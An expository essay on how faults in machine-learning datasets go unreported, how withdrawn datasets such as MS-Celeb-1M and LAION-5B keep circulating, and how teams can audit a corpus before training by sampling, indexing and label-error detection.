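A team that drops or repairs a dataset usually tells nobody, though what it learned could save the next team weeks of work. In their 2021 audit, Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that nobody had reported most of the faults they found, except perhaps in anecdotes. Many of these faults were probably unknown, since users often hadn't opened the files. Teams must have found others without reporting them, and people in the field offer several explanations for why.

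### Negative results and low credit

Kreutzer and colleagues suspect a publication bias, in which journals and conferences favour successes. If a team trains a translation system on a bad corpus and gets poor results, the failure looks like the team's fault, and a paper about it is hard to publish. They raise this suspicion in one sentence of their audit and do not test it. Testing it would be difficult because unpublished failures leave few traces.

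Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning is bad at correcting itself. The field publishes mainly at conferences, which cannot force a retraction or attach a correction to a paper as journals can. In one of their examples, a researcher found that the inventors of a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned competing algorithm. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, saying the field would not value one. In another, a critique in the journal Distill has 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticised.

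Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge relying on anecdotes and personal experience because peer-reviewed evidence is scarce. Their examples also concern methods and theories, not datasets. A bias against reports of bad data is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

There is better evidence that data work earns little credit. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, interviewed 18 people who had made well-known datasets, including C4 and the LAION image collections. Some saw the work as menial, and one said making datasets was not really a field but "just something people do". Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, interviewed 30 curators and heard similar complaints. One curator called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research".

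People who have spent years on datasets may be especially inclined to feel undervalued, and most of those interviewed in both studies worked in North America or Europe. Still, the complaint about low credit came up in both sets of interviews, more than a year apart. The link from low credit to unreported faults is an inference, but a small one, because correcting someone else's old dataset presumably brings even less credit than making a new one.

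### Nobody to tell

The lack of channels for reporting problems is the best-measured part of the problem. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) examines the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from the hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine (UCI) repository.

| Information on the download page | All 100 | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
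|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts or maintains the dataset | 84% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| How to contact the owner | 30% | 20% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Updates to the dataset | 38% | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A list of corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues checked only the pages where people download the data, so they would have missed corrections in a paper or code repository. The figures are also several years old, and Hugging Face is much larger now. But it is hard to believe that none of 100 popular datasets had a mistake worth listing.

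Copies of a dataset make it harder to find the person responsible for it. A community member uploaded TweetEval, a collection of tests based on tweets, to Hugging Face, and the credit to its makers was lost. Someone who found a fault in that copy might not have known whom to tell.

Makers also have trouble reaching users. They can post a notice when they discover a fault, but they have no list of people to send it to. Zhao's interviewees could not track who was using their data. They could look for citations, but many papers cite a dataset's paper only for its ideas. Checking published models doesn't help much either, because few disclose their training datasets. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, of which only 14 percent did so.

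Someone also has to answer the reports that do arrive. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that no university or company wants to spend millions every year maintaining a dataset.

### What a reporter gains and risks

Suppose a useful report takes two hours to write, and 50 later teams would each lose ten hours to the same fault. If one team in five reads the report, it saves 100 hours, but none of that time goes back to the person who wrote it. People who report software bugs usually want the next version to work, whereas a data user can solve the problem by fixing or deleting their own copy. Larson and Leach, who audited RVL-CDIP, remark that dataset makers leave repairs to a community that mostly will not do them. This explanation is inferred from incentives, and nobody appears to have asked people who dropped a dataset why they didn't report its faults.

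Disclosing a dataset's flaws can also count against the people who disclose them. Zamir, who worked on the UCF101 video dataset, told Orr and Crawford that authors who describe their data's flaws get more rejections, because reviewers "would just look at limitations and copy-paste into a review". Some other interviewees shared this impression, but it is not based on a count of rejections. The team that selected fine-tuning data for business use did something similar when it excluded datasets whose makers had mentioned a commercial model.

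A user who blames the data takes a risk too, especially a junior one. Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that young researchers who can't reproduce a famous laboratory's work may face unfair criticism and doubt themselves. They add that disputes on social media can turn into personal attacks, and that the critic with the larger following may win. An unreviewed accusation can also harm researchers whose work was sound, so some caution about going public is reasonable.

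Curators also worry about the law. One of Zhao's interviewees worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law did not allow its release. Others stored only the web addresses of images to avoid breaching copyright, accepting that some links would break. These accounts are good evidence that legal fears affect what curators collect and release, but not that anyone hid a known fault for legal reasons, though a person who had done so would be unlikely to tell an interviewer.

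### Datasets that stay private

Someone who doubts the quality of a dataset they made can avoid reporting its problems by not releasing it. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, surveyed 81 language-technology researchers in 31 countries. Among those who had kept a dataset in a private repository, the most common reason was privacy, followed by doubt about the quality of the data.

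Ranathunga and de Silva find this worrying because the paper based on the data is already public and its claims may not be entirely correct. Withholding the dataset protects other teams from training on it, but it also stops them from checking the paper, and the paper's readers get no warning.

This result was measured, but in a small group. Most respondents had not withheld anything, and about 90 percent had released a dataset at some point. The two researchers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts, and almost nobody from East Asia replied. The survey asked dataset makers about their own data, so it provides little evidence about users who find faults in somebody else's.

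Even released data is often hard to comment on. Ranathunga and de Silva read the first 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language resources, and 56 presented new datasets. About 80 percent described the data as available, but only five used a public repository such as Hugging Face. A file on Google Drive has no discussion page where a user could leave a warning.

Failing to report problems can also waste effort on a larger scale. Within a few years, two groups started building a WordNet, a database of word meanings, for Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. Neither group finished, and neither version is available today.

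### Where reports turn up

Most public reports are informal. Kaggle and Hugging Face have discussion pages where users can comment on a dataset, and GitHub lets anyone open an "issue". *DCA-Bench* (2024), which uses such reports to test fault-finding software, counts a GitHub report as verified once the maintainers confirm it, usually with a link to the proposed fix. Zenodo, a large archive for research data, has no feedback mechanism, according to the same paper. Whether a user can report a fault publicly therefore depends on where the dataset is hosted.

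Other reports are in research papers, often in an appendix, like the one that explains why a team dropped two fact-checking datasets. Occasionally the faults are the subject of the paper. In *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments*, Prenner and Robbes (2025) describe problems they ran into while using several large datasets for software that repairs programs. Someone who goes straight to a dataset's download page can easily miss both kinds of report.

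No published study appears to count reports of faults in datasets, or how often dataset makers reply to them. The Hugging Face studies that *When Models Meet Users* describes cover models, documentation and forum questions. The closest study is *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (2023), which collected 24,953 issues from 576 AI projects on GitHub. Maintainers or users had closed 67.5 percent of them, half of those within five days.

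That is less encouraging than it sounds, because the issues cover every sort of question about the software, and a closed issue is not necessarily a solved one. Only 7.8 percent of the projects used labels to sort their issues, so finding the complaints about data would mean reading through the issues. The projects also accompanied research papers, and their developers may have been more responsive than someone who uploaded a spreadsheet years ago.

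### Public lists of errors

Common Crawl (2024) announced a public list of known faults in late October of that year. By November 2026, its *Errata* had 21 entries. Most give the first and last crawl affected, and 11 credit whoever reported the fault, in one case a person known only as "NL" on Discord.

Some of the entries matter a great deal to people who build corpora. Until November 2016, a bug kept pages in older text encodings from being converted correctly, so the ready-made text files from those years can contain garbled text. From September 2022 to October 2023, a configuration error kept the crawler from visiting some two-part country domains (the .co.uk type), a gap nobody could have found by reading the pages it did collect.

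The list is a good model for reporting faults in collection software. None of its entries covers spam, false language labels or copied pages, the faults auditors of web corpora mostly complain about. The list also depends on an organisation that releases data regularly and has staff to investigate reports.

Small teams can make similar promises. *MatPROV* (2025), a dataset about how chemists synthesise materials, promises to publish errata on Hugging Face and GitHub when needed and to keep the old version when the data are updated. It had no errata at release, so the promise had not yet been tested.

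Hosting sites could encourage dataset makers to list known mistakes by adding a field for them. Rondina and colleagues found that makers' documentation closely followed the site's layout. Links to papers that used the data appeared on 92 percent of the Hugging Face pages and all the UCI pages, since both sites had a place for them, and on none of the Kaggle or OpenML pages. The effect would probably be smaller for mistakes, which are less pleasant to list than papers.

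### Credit for audits and critiques

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a separate track for papers about datasets, which Orr and Crawford's interviewees praised for making data work more visible. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets track and said it welcomed negative results and critical analyses. The track already covered audits of existing datasets. Its papers appear in the same proceedings as those from the main track, so researchers can list an audit on their CVs as a NeurIPS paper, just as they would a paper on a new model.

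NeurIPS has also tightened its rules for new datasets. Its call for papers requires a lasting host and, for any dataset over 4 gigabytes, a small sample that reviewers can inspect. Makers must also supply a machine-readable description with fields on responsible use. The track's chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, warned in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (2026) that submissions without those fields would be flagged in review. These rules should catch some faults before release, but they don't oblige makers to deal with the ones that users find later.

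Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to go further and create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge criticisms of published work, the criticised authors could take part in the review, and researchers could submit critiques of their own earlier papers. The last option would suit dataset makers, who often know their data's faults best.

The proposal appeared in the position paper track at NeurIPS 2025. The conference did not adopt it for 2026, when authors could choose between the main track, the Evaluations and Datasets track, and the position paper track. Part of the idea remains in the invitation to submit critical analyses.

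A conference paper is also a slow and laborious way to report a small fault. Authors who submitted to the 2026 track by the 6 May deadline had to wait until 24 September for a decision. Tracks like this can reward a long audit, but they offer nothing to a user who finds within an hour that most of a file is garbled.

### Bug reports for data

A dataset's users need defect reports that are more like software bug reports, which name the version, describe how to reproduce the fault and show whether anyone has confirmed or fixed it. A dataset report would give the version, how many items were read, how many were bad, a few examples and the maker's reply. The researcher who read 100 items from LIAR-RAW and accepted only 38 could have filed such a report in a few minutes.

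By 2026, much of what people need to report data problems exists, including GitHub issues and the discussion pages on Hugging Face and Kaggle. *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* found that detailed descriptions, labels and a named person responsible can all help to get an issue resolved, but few projects used labels or named a person responsible. Better forms won't help a dataset whose maker no longer maintains it, so Zhao and colleagues want funders to pay for maintenance and the field to treat it as a research contribution.

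Sites that host datasets could do part of this work without the maker. Zamir suggested adding a label to the download page to list newly found limitations and point to better datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) likewise argues that hosting sites should review the benchmarks' quality and support corrections. One of its examples is German Credit, a 1994 dataset of bank customer records that researchers use to test predictions of who will repay a loan. In 2019 a researcher donated a corrected version as a separate dataset, South German Credit, but the faulty original has remained in wide use.

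## What happens after a dataset is withdrawn

The faulty version of German Credit has stayed online, so its continued use is no surprise. But people also keep using datasets that their makers have taken down. Withdrawal closes the official download page but doesn't remove the copies people have saved, the datasets they have built from those copies or the models they have trained on them.

### Six withdrawals

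*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examines six datasets that their makers withdrew, wholly or in part, after public criticism.

| Dataset | Criticism | What its makers did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Offensive labels on photographs of people | Removed over 600,000 images in 2019 and kept the rest | A published review, which judged 1,593 of 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive |
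| Tiny Images | Slurs and offensive images | Took it offline in 2020 | A letter on its website |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Scraped photographs of "celebrities", some of them private people | Deleted it in 2019 | None on the website; Microsoft told the Financial Times that the research challenge was over |
| Duke MTMC | Campus videos that broke the university's research ethics rules | Deleted it in 2019 | None on the website; an apology in the student newspaper |
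| MegaFace | Use of Flickr photographs that may have broken an Illinois privacy law | Stopped distributing it | Its goals were met and upkeep was a burden |
| HRT Transgender | Use of YouTube videos without their creators' consent | Stopped giving access | None on the website; the lead researcher told The Verge that it held only links |

Only the Tiny Images team asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Someone who finds MS-Celeb-1M on a file-sharing site, and then finds that its official page is dead, can't tell whether the page disappeared because a server failed, a competition ended or the people in the photographs objected. A reviewer who sees the dataset in a submitted paper has the same problem.

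Luccioni and colleagues found that MS-Celeb-1M, Duke MTMC, MegaFace and Tiny Images still circulated widely and appeared in new research. Somebody had uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Copies of ImageNet with the offensive categories were also still circulating. They report no later use of HRT Transgender, which its lead researcher had stopped sharing three years before the press noticed it. All six datasets had attracted publicity, which put pressure on their makers to explain themselves, so obscure datasets probably disappear with even less notice.

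### Copies, derived datasets and models

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how much people kept using datasets after their withdrawal. They point out that a withdrawal can work by making data hard to get or by persuading people that they shouldn't use it. The April 2019 withdrawals of MS-Celeb-1M and Duke MTMC did little to achieve either.

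The three researchers read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. Among papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of Duke MTMC, which suggests roughly 270 and 370 uses in all. Some of that research probably began before April 2019. The researchers treat their counts as minimums because they could not find every derived dataset.

They found no remaining copy of the original Duke MTMC, but researchers had mostly been using a derived dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID. It consists of images of people cropped from the original videos and is used to test whether software can recognise the same person again. Deleting the videos therefore affected few of the people whom the withdrawal should have stopped.

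MS-Celeb-1M spread further. Besides the full copies, Peng and colleagues found five derived datasets that still contained its images and 20 GitHub repositories that still offered models trained on it. The original licence allowed only non-commercial research and forbade redistribution, but it disappeared along with the official page. Of the 21 model repositories they had identified, 18 used licences that permit commercial use. One commenter in an online discussion said people assume data licences don't cover trained models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

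Derived datasets can also inherit faults from their source. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two widely used tests of image recognition, came from Tiny Images and stayed in use after it was withdrawn. Luccioni and colleagues found that nobody systematically re-examines derived datasets when their source is withdrawn.

Deleting a dataset does not change the models already trained on it. A regulator can order a company to delete those models too. A settlement that the US Federal Trade Commission finalised in 2021 required the photo app company Ever to delete the photographs of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads. Regulators can do this only when they can identify the company and have a legal case against it.

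In *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) looked for public GitHub projects that were still using seven withdrawn datasets in December 2022. Most of the seven were collections of photographs of people.

| Withdrawn dataset | Projects using it, December 2022 |
|---|---|
| MegaFace | 8 |
| VGGFace | 5 |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 4 |
| Brainwash | 4 |
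| Tiny Images | 2 |
| Duke MTMC | 2 |
| UCCS | 0 |

Chen and colleagues found four projects for MS-Celeb-1M, compared with the 21 Peng's team had found, and concluded that use was falling. The comparison is weak because Peng's team counted repositories that offered trained models, while Chen's team searched the web for projects by the dataset's name. In a separate sample of popular image-processing projects, 116 named their datasets, and six of those used a withdrawn one. These figures are four years old and don't cover private code, where a company can keep using a dataset without leaving a public trace.

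### LAION-5B

The best-known dataset to be withdrawn is LAION-5B, which was made for training image generators. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, had collected about 5.85 billion image links from Common Crawl, each with the descriptive text from its web page. The dataset doesn't include the images, so anyone who trains on it has to download them. Stability AI trained early versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

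In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had investigated after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard about the Spanish caption on one entry, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Thiel compared the images with databases of known abuse images, searched for others that resembled the matches, and used classifiers to find more candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. LAION had filtered the data for such material before release.

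LAION took down LAION-5B, its derived datasets and an earlier collection, LAION-400M, on 19 December. It asked everyone who had LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspected links. It also complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. People who find security holes in software usually warn its maker privately first. An earlier warning would have let LAION stop downloads sooner, but it would not have removed the copies people had already made.

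### How LAION cleaned the dataset

LAION released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) describes how its team removed the links without looking at the pictures. The team used hashes, short codes that software computes from a file. Identical files produce the same code, so a child protection organisation can share a list of codes without sharing any images. LAION already had codes for the images in LAION-5B because it had computed them in early 2023 to guard against someone secretly replacing the pictures behind the links.

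The Canadian Center for Child Protection supplied 14 million codes, the UK's Internet Watch Foundation 2.2 million, some of them for web addresses, and Thiel 3,114. The three lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches respectively. LAION gives the total as 2,236, less than their sum of 2,861, presumably because the lists overlap. It removed all of those links, as well as links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

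LAION goes too far in calling 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse material and saying the figure rules out claims of many thousands. This kind of matching, like Amazon's scan of its training data, finds only images already on a list of known abuse images, and exact hashes also miss resized or compressed copies.

A second filter offers some protection against images that are not on any list. A classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be unsafe scored nearly all the matched images above 0.99 and none below 0.95. LAION therefore removed the roughly 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. For a stricter version, it lowered the cut-off to 0.45, which removed 176 million entries, or 3 percent, including most sexual content. Researchers must give their affiliation to download either version.

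The cleaning addressed safety and privacy, but LAION-5B had other defects. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), which builds a smaller dataset from Re-LAION-5B, cites an estimate that the original contained 700 million duplicate images, most of which presumably remain in the cleaned version.

### The old copies and the models

People who still held the old version could clean it by comparing it with the new one and deleting every entry that LAION had dropped. LAION dropped tens of millions of entries, nearly all of them legal, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few links lead to abuse images. A list of only the 2,236 links would have been a directory of suspected abuse material. But LAION has no way to make people clean their copies.

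Even LAION's own members could be unsure how well a derived dataset had been filtered. In an undated Hugging Face discussion titled *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, the user mattmdjaga asked whether a filtered subset that was still online had been checked. A LAION member answered that the subset had probably gone through a filter for sexual content, but that no such filter catches everything and LAION did not seem to have the full lists of hashes.

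The models stayed in circulation too. When the cleaned dataset appeared, Thiel praised it and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The older version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had called the most popular model for making explicit images stayed on Hugging Face until the day before the cleaned dataset's release, more than eight months after LAION had taken down the data. The company Runway, which removed the model, described the removal as planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. Like Microsoft's explanation for MS-Celeb-1M, that explanation gave people with a copy no reason to stop using it.

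The affair may also have made later datasets harder to trace. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Stability AI was open about LAION but described a 2024 model as trained on "a wide variety of data", and suggests that public scrutiny may explain the change. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, nobody outside the companies will know which models used the next dataset to be withdrawn.

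### Corrections that don't reach the corpus

Scientific journals withdraw papers through a formal system with public notices and a shared database, so retractions should be easier to track than withdrawn datasets. Training corpora still do not reflect most retractions. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers for training language models. Gracia preregistered the study, writing down the method, checks and expected results before running each step.

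Gracia looked for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, matching them by title and year, and got 12,651 matches. In the first check only 25 of 30 matches were right, so the step failed the standard set in advance. Gracia kept the matching rule and measured its errors on a new sample, in which 145 of 150 matches were right:

12,651 × 145 / 150 ≈ 12,229

That is about one in three of the papers searched, and nearly half of those in health and biology. For 115 of the 145 confirmed papers (79 percent), the corpus contained no mention of the retraction.

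These papers are not all false. Retraction notices often give several reasons. Of the notices for the matched papers, 27 percent cited errors or unreliable results, 11 percent cited plagiarism and 10 percent cited duplicate publication. A plagiarised paper may be accurate, but developers cannot tell from the corpus which papers were retracted for errors and which for other reasons.

Five other checks failed. A rule for finding errors in legal texts passed only 24 of 30 cases, and Gracia changed it before it passed a new test. Two attempts to estimate how often corrected errors circulate on the web failed, so Gracia used a minimum count instead. An attempt to count papers in peS2o that cite retracted work failed because the corpus has almost no reference lists. A reading of how later papers use retracted ones confirmed 24 of 32 citations, short of the 28 the plan required.

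Gracia reports all of this openly, but one AI model, Claude, made nearly all the judgments, and a law student reviewed only some of the legal examples. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool. The retraction count is probably accurate to within a few hundred papers, because comparing titles is simple, but nobody else has repeated the count.

The same study found a worse record for EU law. The EU publishes corrections to its acts separately and leaves the original text in place. In one legal training dataset, 1,989 of the 2,082 passages the EU had corrected, or 95.5 percent, still contained the original error. One French passage, for example, required employers to keep working-time records for at least one year, but the corrected minimum is two.

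When Gracia showed five language models both versions of 59 such passages, they picked the corrected one 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99 percent of the time. Gracia did not test labels in training data, which are much harder for a model to use than labels in a prompt. A separate comparison found no sign that training on legal data made a model prefer the errors, so the study does not show that the models' mistakes came from these datasets.

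### Reports, lists and permanent pages

Luccioni and colleagues propose that makers who give up a dataset publish a deprecation report with six parts:

- the reasons, including who might be harmed;
- how they will restrict access, warn users and deal with derived datasets;
- a way to appeal;
- a timeline;
- rules for who may still see the data, and for what purpose;
- a check by conferences that new papers don't use it.

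FaceFeels, an invented dataset of six million scraped faces, illustrates the plan. The lab that made it emails everyone who downloaded it, asks other sites to remove their copies, and allows 30 days for appeals. The lab keeps one copy, which approved researchers can use to audit systems but not to train them. The plan depends on the lab having kept its users' email addresses.

The proposal also calls for a central list of deprecated datasets, run by a major conference or professional body, where anyone could report a fault. The list could help a reader who has found a copy of a withdrawn dataset on another site, if they think to check it. It would need steady funding, and makers who fear lawsuits may not fully explain why they withdrew a dataset. Luccioni and colleagues accept that a report may have to leave out some legal detail.

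Hosting sites can do part of this automatically. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* recommends that they give a dataset a new version number whenever a file changes, and keep a permanent page with the deprecation report and original description after the data is gone. The page would have a DOI, a fixed identifier like those used for journal articles. A study that Luccioni and colleagues cite found that only about 3 percent of computer vision datasets had a DOI. When Kaggle removed the facial paralysis images, it left an error page instead of a permanent record.

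Withdrawal is simpler for benchmarks than for training data. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can test an existing model on a replacement benchmark but would have to retrain the model to replace its training data. The paper's framework for withdrawing benchmarks has three stages. In the assessment stage, reviewers decide whether the benchmark still measures what it should, looking for faults such as leaked questions, wrong answers and scores too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. One audit found errors in 57 percent of the questions it analysed from the virology section of MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. In the reporting stage, reviewers publish the reasons for withdrawal, the affected version, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to read past scores. In the notification stage, they post the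 notice where the benchmark first appeared and contact its main users directly.

Reviewers can also retire part of a benchmark and repair the rest. San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds, so two panels could reach different decisions about the same error rate.

Their most useful addition is that a government agency, industry body or public-interest group could issue the report when a benchmark's makers have moved on or don't want to withdraw it. The process would include independent experts and a way to appeal. They suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of deprecated tests for dangerous capabilities, and that companies selling models in the EU update their documentation when a test is added. Companies have little reason to retire a benchmark on which their models do well, so if the decision were left to them, they would often not make it.

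### What researchers lose

Removing a dataset can make earlier research impossible to repeat and stop critics from studying what was wrong with the data. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M two years before its takedown, describes serious problems in the collection but recommends a more restrictive licence rather than retraction, because researchers already struggle to get access to such data. LAION makes a similar case for openness, arguing that outsiders found the abuse links only because they could inspect the data, which they cannot do with a company's private corpus.

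Licences have a poor record of restricting how datasets are used. For example, 18 repositories of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M have licences that allow commercial use. LAION strongly advises against using Re-LAION-5B in industry, but released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

Controlled access works better for data that is legal to hold but harmful to spread, such as scraped faces. Auditors can still examine the data, and the public record still shows what it was. But a university can't simply keep child abuse images in a restricted archive. For those, researchers have only the hashes, the counts and a cleaned replacement.

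LAION argues that removing a few percent of the entries does not much affect the dataset's value as a shared reference. That is plausible for new experiments, but nobody can use Re-LAION-5B to repeat an old one exactly. Exact repetition was never guaranteed, because the dataset is a list of links and some stop working. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes an alternative, a collection of openly licensed images with known provenance. Such images rarely come with the captions needed to train an image generator, so anyone who uses them has to find or write captions.

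## Checking a corpus before training on it

A team can check a corpus in a few days before it pays for a training run. It makes sense to start by asking questions and reading, which take little effort and help the team decide what to look for later with software.

### How the corpus was assembled

A team can't find missing data by reading the data it has, as Common Crawl's skipped country domains showed, so it has to ask how the data was produced. *PRITES* (Huang and Lam, 2025) sets out questions for each stage of a web scrape, covering which sites the collectors meant to visit, how many requests failed, how software turned pages into records, and what the finished records represent.

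Often nobody can answer, because common scraping tools fetch a page, pull out the wanted values and throw the page away, and most do not track failed requests. Huang and Lam add that collectors tend to look at some of the pages, write rules that fit those, and assume the rest are similar. If a page doesn't fit the rules but causes no error, the wrong value goes into the dataset. Their example is a set of alcohol prices that a company had scraped and that they wanted to use for public health research. Talking regularly with the company helped them decide which questions they could answer with the prices.

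It also helps to write down what the corpus should contain before looking at it. Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Data*, built a dashboard where a team enters the distributions it expects, such as the mix of ages, and sees the real ones plotted over them as data comes in. A team that downloads a corpus can do the same with languages, websites and years. A large gap means either the corpus has a fault or the team has misunderstood it.

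### Reading a random sample

The team should sample each subset separately, because an average over the whole corpus can hide a worthless part. A subset is any part with its own origin, such as a language, a source or a label category. Software should pick the items at random from the entire subset.

The team also has to choose whether to sample documents with equal probability or in proportion to their length. Equal probability estimates the share of documents that have a given property, while sampling by length estimates the share of the training text that does. The two shares can differ a lot, as they did for the text that C4's blocklist removed.

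Suppose a reader finds no defects in 100 items. If a share *p* of the subset is defective, the chance of drawing 100 good items is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If about 3 percent of the documents in a subset are defective, a random sample of 100 has about a 5 percent chance of containing no defects. A clean sample of 100 is therefore still consistent with a defect rate of about 3 percent, which would be 3 million bad documents in a subset of 100 million.

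If the reader finds defects, the observed share *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of items read. The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way. For 50 defects in 100 items, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 40 and 60 percent.

| Items read | Defect rate that a clean sample still allows | Margin either way if half are defective |
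|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22 points |
| 100 | 3% | 10 points |
| 400 | 0.7% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 point |

When a corpus is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects how much a team can learn from the sample. A team learns about as much from a hundred documents drawn from a billion as from a hundred drawn from a hundred thousand.

The two-standard-error rule breaks down when the share is close to zero, as in NLLB's English–Lombard file, where the reader found one usable pair in 100. An exact calculation sets the lower limit at 0.025 percent, the share at which a reader would find one or more usable pairs in such a sample only 2.5 percent of the time. It sets the upper limit at about 5.4 percent, the share at which a reader would find one or none equally rarely. The file has 8.7 million pairs, so it could hold roughly 2,000 to 475,000 usable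 ones. The lower figure is less than the 6,193 pairs that people translated for OLDI Seed, and the higher one is more than 75 times as many. The sample shows that nearly all of the file is unusable, but not whether the usable pairs are worth extracting. If the reader checked 1,000 pairs and found ten usable ones, the range would narrow to about 42,000 to 160,000.

These intervals cover only random sampling error. Larson and Leach's 2023 sample from RVL-CDIP had a margin of about 0.4 points, but its estimate was 0.9 points below what the full reading later found. They suspect that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages, and that some errors become visible only across many pages. Press releases, for example, appeared in both the news and presentation categories. Readers also kept finding cases that the written definitions didn't settle, so the team revised the definitions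 throughout the two years. For defects that depend on judgement, it is worth having a second person read the same sample.

### Searching and counting the whole corpus

Finding rare defects requires software that checks every item. The simplest kind computes counts, such as documents per website, words per document and how often each passage repeats. These counts can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. In Caswell and colleagues' Oromo corpus, a list of the most common words would have shown "essay" near the top. In RVL-CDIP, 494 pages contain the phrase "image not available", and 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels learned to classify such pages as advertisements.

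Other tools build an index so that people can search for a phrase. One type of index, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and software can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 halvings, so it finishes almost at once, but the index can take up more space than the text.

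With such an index, a team can search for benchmark questions or for the marker strings that Anthropic puts in its published transcripts. But the team has to know what to search for, and an exact search misses reworded copies.

Copies of scanned pages are harder to find than copies of text. Standard tools reduce each image to a short fingerprint, but noise can give two scans of the same page different fingerprints, and so can different details filled in on the same form. Larson and Leach used a model to convert every page into a list of numbers, then kept the ten most similar training pages for each test page. This left about 400,000 pairs, instead of 12.8 billion, for a slower comparison of image details and text.

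The overlap with the training data ranged from 2 percent of test pages for file folders to 82 percent for specifications, which is another reason to measure each subset. The overlap was almost the same for validation pages, so the copies are spread throughout the dataset and a new random split would have the same problem. A team has to group the copies first and then keep each group on one side of the split.

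Another worthwhile check is to train a small classifier on information that shouldn't predict the label. A classifier that used only the original file names identified the document type in RVL-CDIP 68.8 percent of the time, though part of that score came from overlap between the splits. If a file name predicts the label that well, a high score on the benchmark doesn't prove that a model can read documents.

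### Looking for label errors

Confident learning, the method that missed most of the wrong labels in RVL-CDIP, looks for labels that a trained model disbelieves. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data and use it to predict labels for the rest. Repeat with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. Each prediction is a set of probabilities, such as 90 percent "memo" and 8 percent "letter".
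2. For each label *j*, average the probability of *j* over the items that have that label. This average is the label's threshold, *t*ⱼ. It makes allowance for labels that the model is usually unsure about.
3. If an item has one label but its probability for another label *j* is at least *t*ⱼ, count it as probably belonging to *j*.
4. Use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, flag about that many items, starting with the labels the model finds least likely, and have people review them.

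If the threshold for "memo" is 0.8, the method counts a page labelled "letter" as a probable memo when the model gives "memo" a probability of 0.9, but not when it gives 0.75.

The method works well when errors are rare and random. Suppose annotators accidentally mislabel 5 memos in every 100 as letters. The model trains on 95 similar pages with the right label and predicts "memo" for all 100, so the five mistakes show up where its predictions differ from the labels. Now suppose annotators label every memo with a printed letterhead as a letter. The model has no examples that contradict those labels, so it learns the same rule and its predictions match the wrong labels.

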